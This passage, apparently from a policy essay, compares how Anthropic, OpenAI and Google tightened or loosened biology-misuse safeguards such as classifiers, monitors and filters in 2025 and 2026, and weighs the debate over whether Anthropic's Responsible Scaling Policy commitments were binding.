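| First stricter safeguards | Classifiers on Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Two-tier monitor on ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | "System-level interventions" on Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 |
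| Later moves towards strictness | Near-total biology blocks on Fable 5, June 2026 | Monitors on GPT-5, then activation classifiers, July 2026 | Stricter filters on Gemini 3.1 Pro by July 2026 |
| Later moves the other way | Narrower blocks, August 2026 | No live blocks for approved users of GPT-Rosalind | New definition of the critical level, September 2025 |
| Published cost for biology | Overhead and flag rates | None separate from other subjects | None |

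Anthropic has the fullest record both of making sacrifices for safety and of pulling back on safeguards. OpenAI has mostly tightened its safeguards, except for customers it has vetted. But it has released too little about costs or lost customers to show how much its strict rule on dual-use help hurt the company.

Google is the hardest of the three to place. The redefinition of its critical level would on its own suggest loosening, but Google kept safeguards on Gemini 3 Pro and had made its filters much stricter by July 2026. The new filters are a real tightening, though they seem to have inconvenienced ordinary users little. If a safeguard is evidence of a company's motives only when it imposes a burden, these filters are almost no evidence of Google's. They may still have done more for the public than some of the measures that biologists noticed.

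### The case for tightening and the case against

Karnofsky makes the most persuasive case that safety practice changed. He writes that without a policy much like this one, Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks as it did. Researchers gave priority to the classifiers largely because the policy created pressure for them. The written goal then helped secure the cooperation the classifiers needed from many departments. Without it, he suggests, some staff would have cared about jailbreaks and others would not, and protection would have been weak.

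He is an Anthropic employee defending Anthropic's record, so his praise should be discounted somewhat. But he was arguing for replacing the old policy at the time, and had reason to emphasize its failures. He also says he is "pretty uncertain" whether this resistance to jailbreaks was worth the effort. He considers helping beginners make chemical and biological weapons a serious harm, but not one of the worst AI could cause, and he values the work partly as preparation for harder problems later. Someone who shares his doubt could accept that safety practice tightened and still think the effort should have gone elsewhere.

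Critics focus on what happened to Anthropic's promises. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic had abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous, and had cited competition as the reason. The LessWrong copy of that post quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, who said he had never believed in the policy and asked readers to notice that he had been right to call it empty. One reader was willing to give him credit but asked where he had said so beforehand.

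In the LessWrong discussion of Karnofsky's post, one participant recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Another objected that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. Karnofsky replied that the idea had included escape clauses from the start and that he had never expected a voluntary pause. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had made a binding commitment.

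Together, these criticisms suggest that the biological classifiers survived because they turned out to be affordable, and that Anthropic rewrote its promises where keeping them threatened to become very expensive, as with protection against insider theft or states. Anthropic comes close to agreeing in its own announcement, which contrasts the reasonable cost of ASL-3 with higher levels that might prove impossible for one company to meet.

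The pattern fits most of the record. It fits the Fable 5 blocks less well, because Anthropic imposed them three and a half months after dropping its pledge to pause, on a model it judged had not crossed the threshold, and they brought it considerable bad publicity. The pattern also fits 2023 to 2025 less well, because Anthropic committed to ASL-3 before anyone knew that the classifiers would have a low overhead. Its first published estimate of the overhead, in January 2025, was nearly a quarter.

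The critics' findings mostly concern future models. A model that clearly could replace the rare specialists in a weapons programme would need protection against states and other well-funded attackers. Anthropic's 2025 policy would have required the company to meet a higher standard or restrict the model. Under the current policy, much of what Anthropic thinks such a model requires is a recommendation to the whole industry, which Anthropic will "strive to advance" but has not promised to follow if other companies do not.
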